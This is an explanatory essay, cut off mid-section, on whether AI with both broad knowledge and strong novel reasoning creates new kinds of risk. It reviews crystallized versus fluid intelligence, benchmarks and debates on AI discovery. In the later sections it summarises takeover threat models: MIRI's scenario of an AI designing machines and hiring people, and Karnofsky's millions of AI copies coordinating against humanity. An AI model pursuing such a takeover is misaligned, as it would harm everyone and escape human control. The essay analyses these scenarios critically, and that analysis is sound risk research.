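# Would AI that combines broad knowledge with novel reasoning pose new kinds of risk?

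## What broad knowledge and novel reasoning mean in an AI system

A large language model is a computer program trained on text, chiefly by predicting the next word. It can then answer questions, write code and carry on a conversation. The training text covers so much of what people have written that the leading models hold more recorded knowledge than any single person. Researchers dispute how well these models reason about problems unlike those in their training. Some expect that a system good at both would bring a new kind of danger. Others think risk grows gradually as models improve. A third group thinks today's models mostly recall what they have absorbed, and that this limit protects people for now. They disagree partly because people use the words "knowledge" and "reasoning" loosely. Psychologists have used a pair of terms for roughly this contrast since the 1940s, and AI researchers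 have borrowed them.

### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms "crystallized intelligence" and "fluid intelligence" in 1943. Crystallized intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skills a person already has, such as recalling that seven times eight is fifty-six. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve a problem without a learned solution. Someone who has never moved furniture relies mostly on fluid intelligence to get a sofa round a bend in the stairs.

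In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) presents letters he found which indicate that Cattell took much of the distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence from Donald Hebb, a psychologist who tested patients after brain surgery. One patient, a 30-year-old man who had undergone surgery on his right temporal lobe, scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests. On tests without language he scored below average, and he failed one of them completely. An examiner who gave only the language tests would have found nothing wrong with him. The split between language and non-language abilities is not quite the same as the one between crystallized and fluid intelligence, but the case shows that a person can be strong in one ability and weak in another, even when the two usually go together in healthy people. There is even less reason to expect such abilities to go together in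 a machine.

In most people, though, the two are hard to separate. John Horn, who developed the theory with Cattell, used a puzzle that shows why. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them (an even number) have one leg and wear a shoe on it, and half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A pupil who has learned algebra calls the number of one-legged patients x, writes x + 2(100 − x)/2, and finds that x cancels, leaving 100. A child who hasn't learned algebra may notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, the same as the one-legged patients, and also get 100. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it came from learned algebra or from reasoning without it.

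Fluid and crystallized abilities also build on each other. Crystallized skills mostly come from earlier fluid reasoning. For example, someone first had to work out how to do long division. Fluid reasoning in turn needs existing knowledge to work with. In *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, Cotton-Barratt (2025) gives the example of mathematicians, who are more likely to prove a new theorem if they have a firm grasp of the old ones and don't need to derive each of them again. Cattell held that intelligence tests at every age measure the "combined resultants of fluid and crystallized ability".

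### Two definitions made for machines

Experimenters can do things to a machine that they can't do to a person, such as control everything it has seen before a test or stop its computation halfway through an answer. Each has led to its own definition.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) criticises AI researchers for measuring skill, which developers can increase simply by using more data. Its example is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough entries, the table will play the game well but be useless at everything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In his formal version, an "intelligent system" practises a task and produces a "skill program", which must then handle new situations without further help from the system.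 He attributes the skill to the program and the intelligence to the system. The system is more intelligent the less built-in knowledge and practice it needed, and the more the new situations differ from the practised ones.

One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably, and it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one among several and proposes a set of puzzles, ARC, to go with it. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

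Cotton-Barratt defines crystallized and fluid intelligence in terms of P(c), a system's performance when it can use an amount of computation c on each answer. Crystallized intelligence is P at a very small c, such as a single pass through a neural network. Fluid intelligence is the improvement from using the full amount of computation available, P(full) − P(small).

These definitions can rank the same system very differently. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that proposes moves without looking ahead and a search procedure that plays out possible continuations before choosing one. Cotton-Barratt counts the network's unaided play as crystallized intelligence and whatever the search adds as fluid intelligence. The search adds a good deal, so AlphaGo ranks high on fluid intelligence. It ranks low on Chollet's definition because it learned from a large collection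 of expert games and then a great many games against itself, and when Chollet wrote, neither AlphaGo nor its successor AlphaZero had found any use outside board games. Both rankings can be right because Cotton-Barratt's measure describes how a finished system works on one task, while Chollet's describes the process that built the system, over many tasks.

For risk, it matters whether a system can solve problems that have no close precedent in its training, regardless of the resources used to build that ability. From here on, "fluid intelligence" and "novel reasoning" refer to this ability. Neither Chollet's measure nor Cotton-Barratt's quite captures it. Chollet's would give a low score to a system that needed an enormous amount of training before it could solve unfamiliar problems in chemistry, though the system would be no less dangerous. Cotton-Barratt's could give a high score to a system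 that gains a lot from extra computation just by carrying out a memorized procedure, such as long multiplication, without meeting anything new.

### How a language model gets its knowledge and its reasoning

The knowledge comes from the first stage of training. Developers run enormous amounts of text through a neural network, have it guess each next word, and adjust the network's internal numbers, its weights, a little after every guess. To guess the word that follows "the capital of Australia is", the network needs the fact, so facts end up encoded in the weights together with grammar, style and common procedures. A model that answers directly from what this training left behind, without a long chain of intermediate reasoning, is a base model in the sense used here. (Engineers also use the term more narrowly, for a model fresh from the first stage and without any later training.)

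The reasoning comes largely from a later stage of training. Researchers noticed that models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. At first this took prompts tailored to each kind of problem. OpenAI's o1 and the models after it, known as reasoning models, write out these steps unprompted because their developers trained them to. OpenAI has not published the details of o1, but the general method is well known from attempts to replicate it. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the steps that led to correct ones. Developers can then train a smaller model on a larger model's chains of thought, a method called distillation.

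Each word in a reasoning model's chain of thought requires another pass through the network and becomes part of the input to the next pass. A longer chain therefore gives the model more computation and more space for intermediate results. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, compares conventional models to fast, intuitive thinking in people and reasoning models to slow, deliberate thinking. It lists long delays and needlessly long chains among the drawbacks of reasoning models.

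Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, carried out something close to Cotton-Barratt's measurement. They had 15 models answer the same exam questions twice, once immediately and once after writing out their reasoning. They took accuracy on the immediate answers as the measure of knowledge, and the gain from the second round as the measure of reasoning. Thinking can repair a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one, so the gain is a balance:

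gain = r × (1 − A) − s × A

Here A is the share of immediate answers that were right, r is the share of wrong answers that thinking corrected, and s is the share of right answers that thinking made wrong.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans 57 subjects, the gain averaged 19.0 percentage points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but scores in political science fell by an average of 3.0 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to missing facts. They say that when a model lacks the knowledge a question requires, reasoning cannot make up for it and only adds noise.

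One pair of models in their results nearly holds knowledge fixed while varying the reasoning. Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B are the same size and both come from Alibaba, which trained QwQ to reason at length. When they answered immediately, they scored about the same, 79.5% for Qwen and 77.7% for QwQ. Thinking first added 1.5 points for Qwen and 7.9 for QwQ. This is only one pair, but the direction is what we would expect from the account above.

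Measuring fluid intelligence as the gain from thinking is a poor way to compare systems that differ a lot in knowledge. Meta's LLaMA 8B gained 5.4 points from thinking and the much larger LLaMA 70B gained only 1.3, so by this definition the larger model has about a quarter of the smaller one's fluid intelligence. Yet thinking corrected roughly two in five of each model's wrong answers, and it made 17.3% of the smaller model's right answers wrong, compared with 7.2% of the larger one's. LLaMA 70B gained less because it had fewer wrong answers to correct.

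The experiment used exam questions, which come in familiar types, so a model that does better on them after thinking may be applying methods it has seen many times. The experiment separates recall from reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much of the reasoning was new.

### Four combinations

If knowledge and novel reasoning can vary separately, a system can have little or much of each.

LLaMA 1B, the smallest LLaMA model that Yang and colleagues tested, has little broad knowledge or novel reasoning. It answered 35.1% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Thinking raised its score by 0.1 points, but also made more than half of its previously correct answers wrong.

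GPT-4, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2023, is the best example of a system with much knowledge but little novel reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems in ten areas of ability, each worth ten points. GPT-4 got 8 for general knowledge and 0 for what the paper calls on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems that require more than learned habits and scripts.

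No real system has strong general reasoning and little knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt imagines one. It would outdo every human on tests of reasoning, with an IQ of perhaps 300 if the scale is still meaningful that high, but it would have only the knowledge available in AD 600. He calls it a naive genius, superb at complicated multi-stage problems but ignorant of the standard answers. It would know nothing of bacteria or electricity, and it could not find out about them by thinking alone, because that would require experiments. Its ignorance would be temporary if it could store its results and build on them, a cycle Cotton-Barratt calls the knowledge production loop, but if its operators reset it after each session, it would start again from AD 600 every time.

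From here on, "the combination" means the remaining case, broad expert knowledge together with strong fluid intelligence. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 moved a long way towards it in 2025, scoring 9 for general knowledge and 7 for on-the-spot reasoning. Other models have since overtaken GPT-5, and the scores measure something more modest than the combination. The knowledge part tests what most well-educated adults have come across, which is far less than a specialist knows and probably less than the model holds. The reasoning part tests deduction, planning, guessing other people's states of mind and inferring a rule from feedback, but often through quite simple tasks, so a 7 does not mean that GPT-5 is a capable researcher.

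Both GPT models also scored 0 for storing new long-term memories, an ability that appears on neither axis. As with the naive genius, this ability determines whether a system retains its discoveries from one day to the next. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the ten areas equally because a system that forgets everything between sessions can still earn 9 of the 100 points for speed. He doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent.

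### Whether human categories fit machines

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), the present-day descendant of Cattell's idea, because they consider it the best-supported model of human cognition. Psychologists built CHC by giving many different tests to many people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. A model of human cognition may not fit AI systems, however.

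Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that applying CHC to language models is a category error, but his experiment gives the claim little support. He scored the models' answers both by exact match with the expected answer and by another language model's judgement, and the two sets of scores barely agreed. On the knowledge questions, every model scored 100% by exact match but between 25% and 62% from the judge. Yet his own worked example shows exact match giving zero to a correct answer because it was a full sentence, which should have lowered the exact-match scores. His printed instructions for the judge also assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is a fault in the scoring.

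Chollet had made a better version of the argument six years earlier, about chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn difficult things, and we can safely expect that person to be good at other things too. We can't expect the same of a chess program, because its makers can give it that skill without giving it any others. We can infer people's untested abilities from their test scores because of how people acquire skills, and decades of evidence from human test-takers cannot show that the same holds for a language model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the CHC theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the later choices of how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them, which need their own justification.

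Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject any single scale of intelligence. They argue that ability varies across an immense number of goals and environments. Any formula that reduces it to one number uses arbitrary weights, and an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. They call AI "strange" because it mixes superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make. So neither a silly error nor a high IQ score shows how capable a system is overall.

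Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless keep the distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence. They regard the two as very different capacities, and what they deny is that anyone can weigh one against the other without being arbitrary. That seems right, and the distinction does not need the human statistics anyway. Whether a training set contained a solution to a given problem, and how much better a system does when it may compute for longer, are facts about the system that an experimenter can in principle check. (In practice developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to come at the question indirectly.)

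Given this objection, good performance on one test does not establish general ability. Whether a system that does well on abstract puzzles can also reason well about virology or military planning has to be tested separately. Yang and colleagues found a gap between mathematics and political science, which gives some reason to expect uneven results. A system may combine broad knowledge with novel reasoning in only some fields.

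### Three tests for "qualitatively new"

A claim that the combination would create a new kind of risk also requires a standard for what counts as a new kind. The three working tests below are this reference's own, not taken from the literature.

1. **The harm was out of reach of existing knowledge.** Imagine a malicious group with every book, paper and database ever written, and unlimited patience to read them. If the group could already do the harm, an AI system that helps with it widens access to an old danger. If it could not, because the method depends on something nobody has yet found out, the danger is new.
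2. **A defence built on lists of known dangers stops working.** Companies that make DNA to order, for example, compare requests with the sequences of known pathogens. A list of this kind protects only against what someone has already thought to put on it.
3. **A step no longer needs a skilled human.** Some harms are rare because one stage takes years of training, and few of the people with that training want to cause them. If a machine can do that stage, the protection goes.

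"Existing knowledge" in the first test means what people have recorded, not everything that follows from it. Otherwise, hardly any discovery made by reasoning would count as new, since someone clever enough could have derived it already.

Not all of the tests require novel reasoning. A model that recalls a known procedure, guides a beginner through it and corrects errors could pass the third with crystallized intelligence alone. A small change to a known danger may be enough to evade a screen that checks a list for exact matches, though a screen based on what a thing does would be harder to evade. Only the first test requires a discovery, and people can make one without AI. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and within seven years people had built a weapon that no one could have built from the earlier literature alone.

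## The view that the combination would create a new kind of danger

Some researchers expect an AI system with broad expert knowledge and strong novel reasoning to make discoveries on the scale of nuclear fission, in many fields and faster than anyone could prepare for them. Their argument combines the work of several authors, who don't all hold every part of it, and it has four premises:

1. Language models already hold more knowledge than any person.
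2. Knowledge is worth far more to a mind that can connect one part of it with another.
3. A system that could connect what these models hold could do science and engineering that nobody has done.
4. Some of the results would be dangerous, and the people who would have to defend against them would not know about them.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The other three need more support.

### A memory without discoveries

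In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why language models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, even though they had memorized practically everything people had written down. Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and would see a cure in that.

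Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, agreed that there had been no big discoveries and said he didn't really have an answer as to why. He guessed that the models had the knowledge but not quite the skill to put it together, though he thought they were "just on the cusp" of managing it. He thought that skill would matter most in biology, where a discovery depends on knowing a great many things, whereas a physicist may need to think up a formula.

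In February 2025 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the question in a post, *Dwarkesh's Question*, and noted that Patel had received no good answers. The post's author had joked in 2023 that models had probably made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but was less sure by 2025. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, that would explain the missing discoveries.

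A fact stored in a model's weights affects an answer only if the text in the model's context prompts the model to recall it. To connect two facts, the model has to recall both while working on the same problem. When a user asks about one disease, the model may never recall a paper from another field that would have helped. A model could therefore hold the two facts needed for a discovery for years without connecting them.

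Patel's question contains two claims. The first is that the models of 2023 had discovered nothing. The second is that anything with their memory and even moderate intelligence would make discoveries. The view that the combination is dangerous needs only the second claim. Any discoveries AI systems have made since 2023 count against the first claim but not the second, which predicts discoveries from a system that gains the missing intelligence. Evidence against the second claim would be a system that reasons well about unfamiliar problems and has all this knowledge, yet still discovers very little.

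Nobody has met a person with such a memory, so the claim about what that person would do rests more on intuition than on evidence. Patel's medical example also makes the work look easier than it is. Two things that cause the same symptom may do so in unrelated ways, and even a good guess at a cure needs a trial. Cotton-Barratt supports only a weaker version of the claim, since he thinks novel problems take flexible thinking as well as knowledge. If he is right, a system with a vast memory and little flexibility would discover little, which fits the models of 2023. How much it would discover with more flexibility remains open.

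By 2026, AI had gained general fluency without also gaining genius-level ability. In 2023, Dario Amodei had forecast systems that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, reports that Patel judged this forecast basically accurate when the two spoke again in 2026. Amodei said in the same conversation that AI had not yet amounted to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that everyone would know if it had.

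### How many connections one mind can see

Simple arithmetic shows why the second premise attracts people. If human knowledge consisted of a million separate facts, they would form about 500 billion pairs, since n facts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A specialist who knew 1% of the facts would know 10,000 of them, which form about 50 million pairs, or 0.01% of the total. In general, a mind that knows a fraction f of the facts knows both facts in only about f² of the pairs.

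If a million facts are divided evenly among a hundred specialists whose fields don't overlap, each specialist sees only the pairs of facts within one field. Together they see 1% of all pairs. In the other 99%, different specialists know the two facts. A single mind that knew all million facts could see every pair. The gap is wider for groups of three facts, where each specialist sees one group in a million and all hundred together see 0.01%.

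The million is an arbitrary figure, but the percentages stay almost the same for any large number of facts. What they leave out is more serious. Almost all pairs are worthless. The melting point of tungsten has nothing useful to do with the date of a medieval treaty, and there are billions of pairs like that. The useful pairs probably cluster inside fields, because fields grow up around facts that bear on each other. (Then again, specialists have searched inside their fields for decades, so the best finds still to be made may lie between them.)

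The calculation also leaves out communication between specialists, who read each other's reviews, go to conferences and share laboratories. A chemist describes a problem over lunch, and a physicist remembers something relevant. This spares them from going through every pair of facts, which they couldn't do anyway. Two specialists with 10,000 facts each have 100 million pairs between them, and at one pair a second they would need more than three years without sleep. Talking works well when the chemist happens to have lunch with the right physicist, but it fails when neither knows that the other has anything to offer. A mind that held all the facts would therefore have a real advantage, though a smaller one than the hundredfold gap in pairs suggests.

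Such a mind would also need some way to tell worthless pairs from those that deserve attention. Even at one cent per pair, examining all 500 billion would cost $5 billion, and examining every group of three would be unaffordable.

### A generator and a critic

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern proposes a way to do the search. He starts from Patel's question and looks for what human researchers have that language models lack. One difference is that a model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing from its own work. Gwern compares this to amnesia and says he knows of no one in history who produced a major novelty while unable to form new memories. People also never stop thinking, so a forgotten word, a bad pun or occasionally a brilliant idea comes to mind hours or years after they stopped working on the subject.

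He suggests that the brain may be trying out pairs of memories in the background and passing only the interesting results to consciousness. A program could imitate this with existing models:

1. It draws two pieces of text at random from a large store.
2. One model, the generator, looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
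4. The program adds the good results to the store, where they can take part in later pairs.

The last step makes this an example of the knowledge production loop. It also lets the program connect three or more facts. Once the program has stored a good connection between A and B, it can pair that connection with C instead of searching every group of three. Gwern points to a statistical model by the economist Charles Jones in which new ideas come from combining old ones. Even when innovators in the model take the easiest ideas first, innovation can continue steadily or explode.

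The scheme relies on people usually finding it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one, just as they can laugh at a pun they could not have made. Gwern accepts that almost all combinations are useless, which would make the search expensive. He guesses from the human case that the cost ratio could be as high as 20 to 1, but also writes that a good version might cost about a hundred times as much per task as the model alone. These are rough guesses, and he offers no experiment in which the loop produces a discovery.

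The critic is a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose one pair in a million is worth having, so 500,000 of the 500 billion are good. Suppose the critic approves all of these and only 1% of the bad pairs. It would still approve 5 billion bad pairs, or 10,000 for every good one. For even half of the approved pairs to be good, the critic could approve at most one in a million bad pairs. Gwern wonders whether the results would need outside review, because a generator that searches for pairs the critic approves will also find the bad pairs the critic mistakenly approves.

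This is more serious in some fields than in others. In verifiable domains such as formal mathematics or code, a program can check answers quickly and exactly, which makes it a nearly perfect critic. In medicine, the final check is a clinical trial. We should therefore expect a daydreaming system to succeed in mathematics and software well before it finds many cures.

Few users would pay twenty times the price for an occasional insight, so Gwern expects the search to be run by researchers, heavy users and AI developers, who could train cheaper models on the results. Others could not easily copy those results by questioning the model, because they would not know what to ask about. This bears on the fourth premise, since a defender who did not run such a search might, for the same reason, have no idea what someone else's had found.

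### The ability that matters

Rob Bensinger and Holden Karnofsky have each tried to identify the ability that would make AI dangerous, and both think recall falls far short of it.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger argues that the threshold to watch is "STEM-level AGI" (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). He means an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at about the level of a capable person. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. He cites the human brain as evidence that such machinery exists, because people can do astrophysics and category theory even though evolution never selected anyone for skill at either.

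Bensinger separates this machinery from knowledge. A STEM-level system might be bad at physics because, like many clever people, it has never studied the subject. In the terms used here, he treats fluid intelligence as the threshold and knowledge as something that multiplies what the system can do. He thinks having all the sciences at once is worth much more than the sum of their separate effects, because progress in one science helps the others, new fields appear where they meet, and one insight can lead to dozens more that depend on it. He also points out that most of us can barely multiply two multi-digit numbers without paper, while a machine might hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory and see directly how they fit together. That would extend the arithmetic of pairs to much larger groups.

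Bensinger explains why recall falls short in a second essay from the same year, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, written after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the case as premises and a conclusion. He writes that repeating or slightly changing what people already know is far easier than advancing science. One could ask endless questions about the physical world, and a mind that does not direct nearly all its effort at the few that matter can waste a lifetime on the rest. A scientist needs rules of thumb that carry over to many kinds of problems, whereas AlphaGo needed only rules of thumb about Go. The worthless pairs pose the same difficulty on a small scale, since a system that knew every fact but couldn't tell which were worth combining would spend its time on pairs like tungsten and treaties.

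The threshold is hard to define. When a reader asked which human the system had to match, Bensinger suggested, without much confidence, the top 5% of Americans with doctorates in these subjects. He judged that GPT-4 lacked some of the necessary machinery, but called this an overall impression from its output. He also offered a threshold that is easier to check, which is AI that can match a smart human across all the scientific work people do in one hard science. That work would include running experiments, so a model that passes exams in the subject, or even proves new theorems in it, might still fall well short.

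Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, chose a different threshold, which he called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He defined it as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many. Karnofsky imagines some models that write papers, others that check them for errors or judge whether the ideas are original, and managers that assign the work. He says PASTA need not be AGI.

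Karnofsky's key point is that no step would be left for people. At present, new ideas make society richer, but the number of people who can have further ideas grows slowly. PASTA systems could design better and cheaper PASTA systems and make copies of them, which would add to the supply of researchers directly. More ideas would lead to more systems, which would produce more ideas. A model that only recalls can make human researchers more productive, but a person still has to think of something new. Karnofsky expects this feedback loop, if it works, to cause an explosion in science, and he lists devastating bioweapons and robot armies among the technologies it might produce.

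AI could reach one threshold without reaching the other. A single brilliant reasoner that cannot run a laboratory might come near Bensinger's threshold but miss Karnofsky's. A large collection of narrow systems might reach Karnofsky's even if only the collection as a whole combined broad knowledge with novel reasoning. Each system would have to find information held by the others, as human specialists do, but software can share its contents much faster than people can talk. In a January 2025 essay, Patel listed the ability to copy and merge AI systems among collective advantages that have nothing to do with raw IQ.

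Karnofsky considers full automation the weakest point in his own case. In *Weak point in "most important century"* he asks what would happen if AI could do only 99% of what science requires. The loop would then depend on people again. If people still did 1% of the work at their usual speed, and the rest had to wait for them, even infinitely fast machines could speed up research no more than a hundredfold. That would rule out an unlimited explosion, but up to a century of research could still happen in a year, which is fast enough to create a danger that nobody had prepared for.

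### From science to catastrophe

The weakest step in the argument is the one from doing science to causing a catastrophe, because the world has many excellent scientists and none of them can overthrow it.

Bensinger answers that thinking is the scarce ingredient. He quotes an earlier MIRI argument about microscopic machines. Cells already contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins, so a mind that understood protein folding well enough could design machines for ribosomes to build. It could earn money online and hire people for the physical steps. In the same passage, MIRI claims that better thinking can bring sudden gains in power, because a design that is 90% right may do nothing. Bensinger admits that MIRI has never written a definitive case for this premise. He says the premise would be false if superior intelligence offered no way to take over the world, or if early systems were not intelligent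 enough to use one.

Several readers objected that the need for experiments limits technological progress. One thought that each tenfold increase in thinking adds only the same fixed amount of progress, because researchers still have to test their ideas and deal with whatever goes wrong. Another doubted that AI could get far in the physical world without long trial and error, and pointed out that evolution had needed billions of years of it. The reply was that humans spread into most of the world's environments within millennia, without waiting for their bodies to adapt, and that computers run far faster than brains.

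The objection is the stronger of the two, because human success came through generations of trial and error, and even a fast mind has to wait for cells to grow. But it does not apply to software attacks, which a system can test in seconds on a copy of the target, whereas a new organism or machine takes weeks or months to make and test. The premise is therefore least plausible for Bensinger's own example and most plausible for harms that a system can develop entirely on a computer.

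*The bullseye framework*, a case against AI doom on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues by contrast that training removes only the flaws that hurt a system at its own job. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories did not affect his chess, and an AI scientist might be just as unreliable outside science. Nobody will have built it to conquer the planet. But the essay concedes that developers may well train AI in strategic planning, persuasion and the control of physical systems, because these skills are also useful for ordinary business.

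Karnofsky thinks AI could endanger humanity without being cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that a system able to do a human's intellectual work from a computer arrives around 2036. Because training such a system takes far more computation than running it, its developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies all worked together against humanity, he argues, we would be in trouble even if none of them were exceptional.

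The count depends on each copy needing little computation to run. If each copy needed a hundred times more computation to come up with new ideas, as in Gwern's higher estimate, the number of copies would fall from several hundred million to several million. That would still be more than ten times the staff of either company, but far less than the population of a large country. Karnofsky also assumes for the sake of argument that the copies want to defeat us and can coordinate. Whether that is true is a question about control, not scientific ability. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique of his essay, adds that he leaves out the geopolitics of the time. Rival governments would be unlikely to ignore a company with hundreds of millions of artificial researchers.

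A new kind of danger requires much less than the defeat of humanity, though. One harmful discovery would be enough if someone were willing to use it and no defence were in place. The discovery might not require new facts. In the 2023 interview, Amodei said that some of what a biological attack requires is scattered across many textbooks and some is in no textbook. Combining scattered knowledge is the skill that Patel found missing. On this narrower reading, the fourth premise is fairly strong, since nobody can have prepared specifically for something that nobody has thought of.

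Defenders might have the same systems, however, and could look for the dangerous discoveries first. Whether they would have time depends on how long AI stays near human level. Bensinger expects AI to pass that level quickly, as Go programs did when they went from losing to professionals to beating the best of them within a year. *The Problem*, a later statement of the same view, considers a long stay at the level of the best human scientists unlikely. Go programs, though, could easily play millions of games against themselves, and experimental science offers nothing comparable. A commenter on *The Problem* replied that if AI systems about as good as people at software, AI research and computer security exist for several years before far stronger systems arrive, the weaker systems will already be in use when the stronger ones appear.

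## The view that risk grows by degrees

Risk may grow by degrees if weaker AI systems are in use for years before stronger ones appear, because people will meet the dangers a few at a time and can prepare for the next. Some writers expect gradual growth because they see no sharp line between recalling knowledge and reasoning. Some think existing knowledge is already dangerous enough, so the risk depends on how many people can use it. Others point out that putting an idea into effect takes experiments, materials, money and institutions. These reasons are independent, so one can be wrong without undermining the others.

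### Whether people have ideas differently

In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the programmer Sean Goedecke takes up Patel's puzzle of why models that know so much have discovered so little. He argues that people get ideas by combining things they have read or experienced, mostly without noticing, and that every idea draws on at least one of these. He is answering the common explanation that a program trained to predict the next word can only reshuffle what people have already written. If he is right, a model that gets better at combining should also get better at having ideas, without needing a separate faculty for it.

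In *AI can obviously create new knowledge* (2025), Andy Masley uses a lower standard for what counts as new. He asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, how many pieces of avocado toast from Washington restaurants would cost as much as renovating the city's Union Station. The answer was about half a billion. Masley counts this as new knowledge because it came with sources, appears to be true, and probably nobody had believed it before. He adds that two web searches would have worked as well. The example refutes the claim that AI can't produce anything new, but it isn't the kind of discovery that people fear could be dangerous.

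Masley finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had hinted at them, and he thinks there is a good chance that language models will never produce radically new concepts. This is a difficulty for the continuity argument, which denies that there is a sharp line between combining old concepts and forming new ones. One could answer that negative numbers also grew out of older ideas, such as debt and subtraction. Researchers could test this by removing every trace of negative numbers from a training set and checking whether the resulting model works them out.

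The best reply to the continuity argument is that even if all ideas are recombinations, some can have much larger consequences than others. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained nuclear fission by combining a puzzling chemical result, an existing model of the atomic nucleus and Einstein's formula for mass and energy. All three were already available, yet combining them led to a new kind of weapon. So we can't predict how dangerous the next idea will be from Goedecke's account of where ideas come from.

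He also admits that the shortage of ideas from language models needs explaining. He suggests that big ideas may come from experiments, which models could not carry out. But that would not explain the shortage in mathematics, which needs no experiments. When he wrote, in the days of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, he knew of no interesting mathematics from a language model, and this part of his essay has aged most. His other suggestion is that nobody had yet built the right harness, one that would do for ideas what coding tools had done for programming. In that case, the ability might arrive quite suddenly once somebody built the harness.

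### Danger without discovery

Most attacks use known methods. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of phishing. An attacker searches social media for a company's employees, writes each of them a convincing email and uses the passwords they give away. None of these steps requires a new idea or is malicious on its own, and a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the purpose is marketing or fraud.

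Wider access to existing knowledge could greatly increase risk, even if AI discovered nothing new. Suppose 10,000 people know how to make a certain weapon and one person in a million would want to use it. The expected number of people who are both able and willing is 10,000 × 0.000001, or 0.01. If AI gave the same ability to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100. These figures are invented, and experts may differ from other people in how willing they are, but the danger in this calculation grows in direct proportion to access.

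Holders of this view disagree about how worried to be. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that people are basically right to fear misuse that kills thousands or millions. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried. They accept that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models, but they consider this no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is widely available online. Restrictions on materials and equipment work the same way wherever an attacker got the instructions.

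Their argument doesn't address what is stopping people, which must be something other than a lack of information if the instructions are online and attacks are still rare. If people lack materials or any wish to kill, AI changes the risk little, but if they lack practical skill, a model that answers questions at every stage could increase it a lot. Researchers have begun to test how much of that skill a model can give novices in a biology laboratory, and AI developers take this into account in their safety thresholds.

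Discoveries are still just as dangerous. People have had years to prepare for known weapons, and may have vaccines, screening lists and trained staff. Against an unknown weapon, they have only whatever general protection happens to work. An AI system could both increase the number of attacks, by widening access to weapons, and make defences more likely to fail, by discovering new weapons. Wider access can itself be a new kind of risk if a machine takes over a step that used to need a skilled human.

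### Limits outside the mind

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so a technology they call "normal" can still be important. Their main claim is that a better model affects society only after someone builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations change how they work. Electricity's gains took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to rebuild their plants around production lines before electric motors saved them much.

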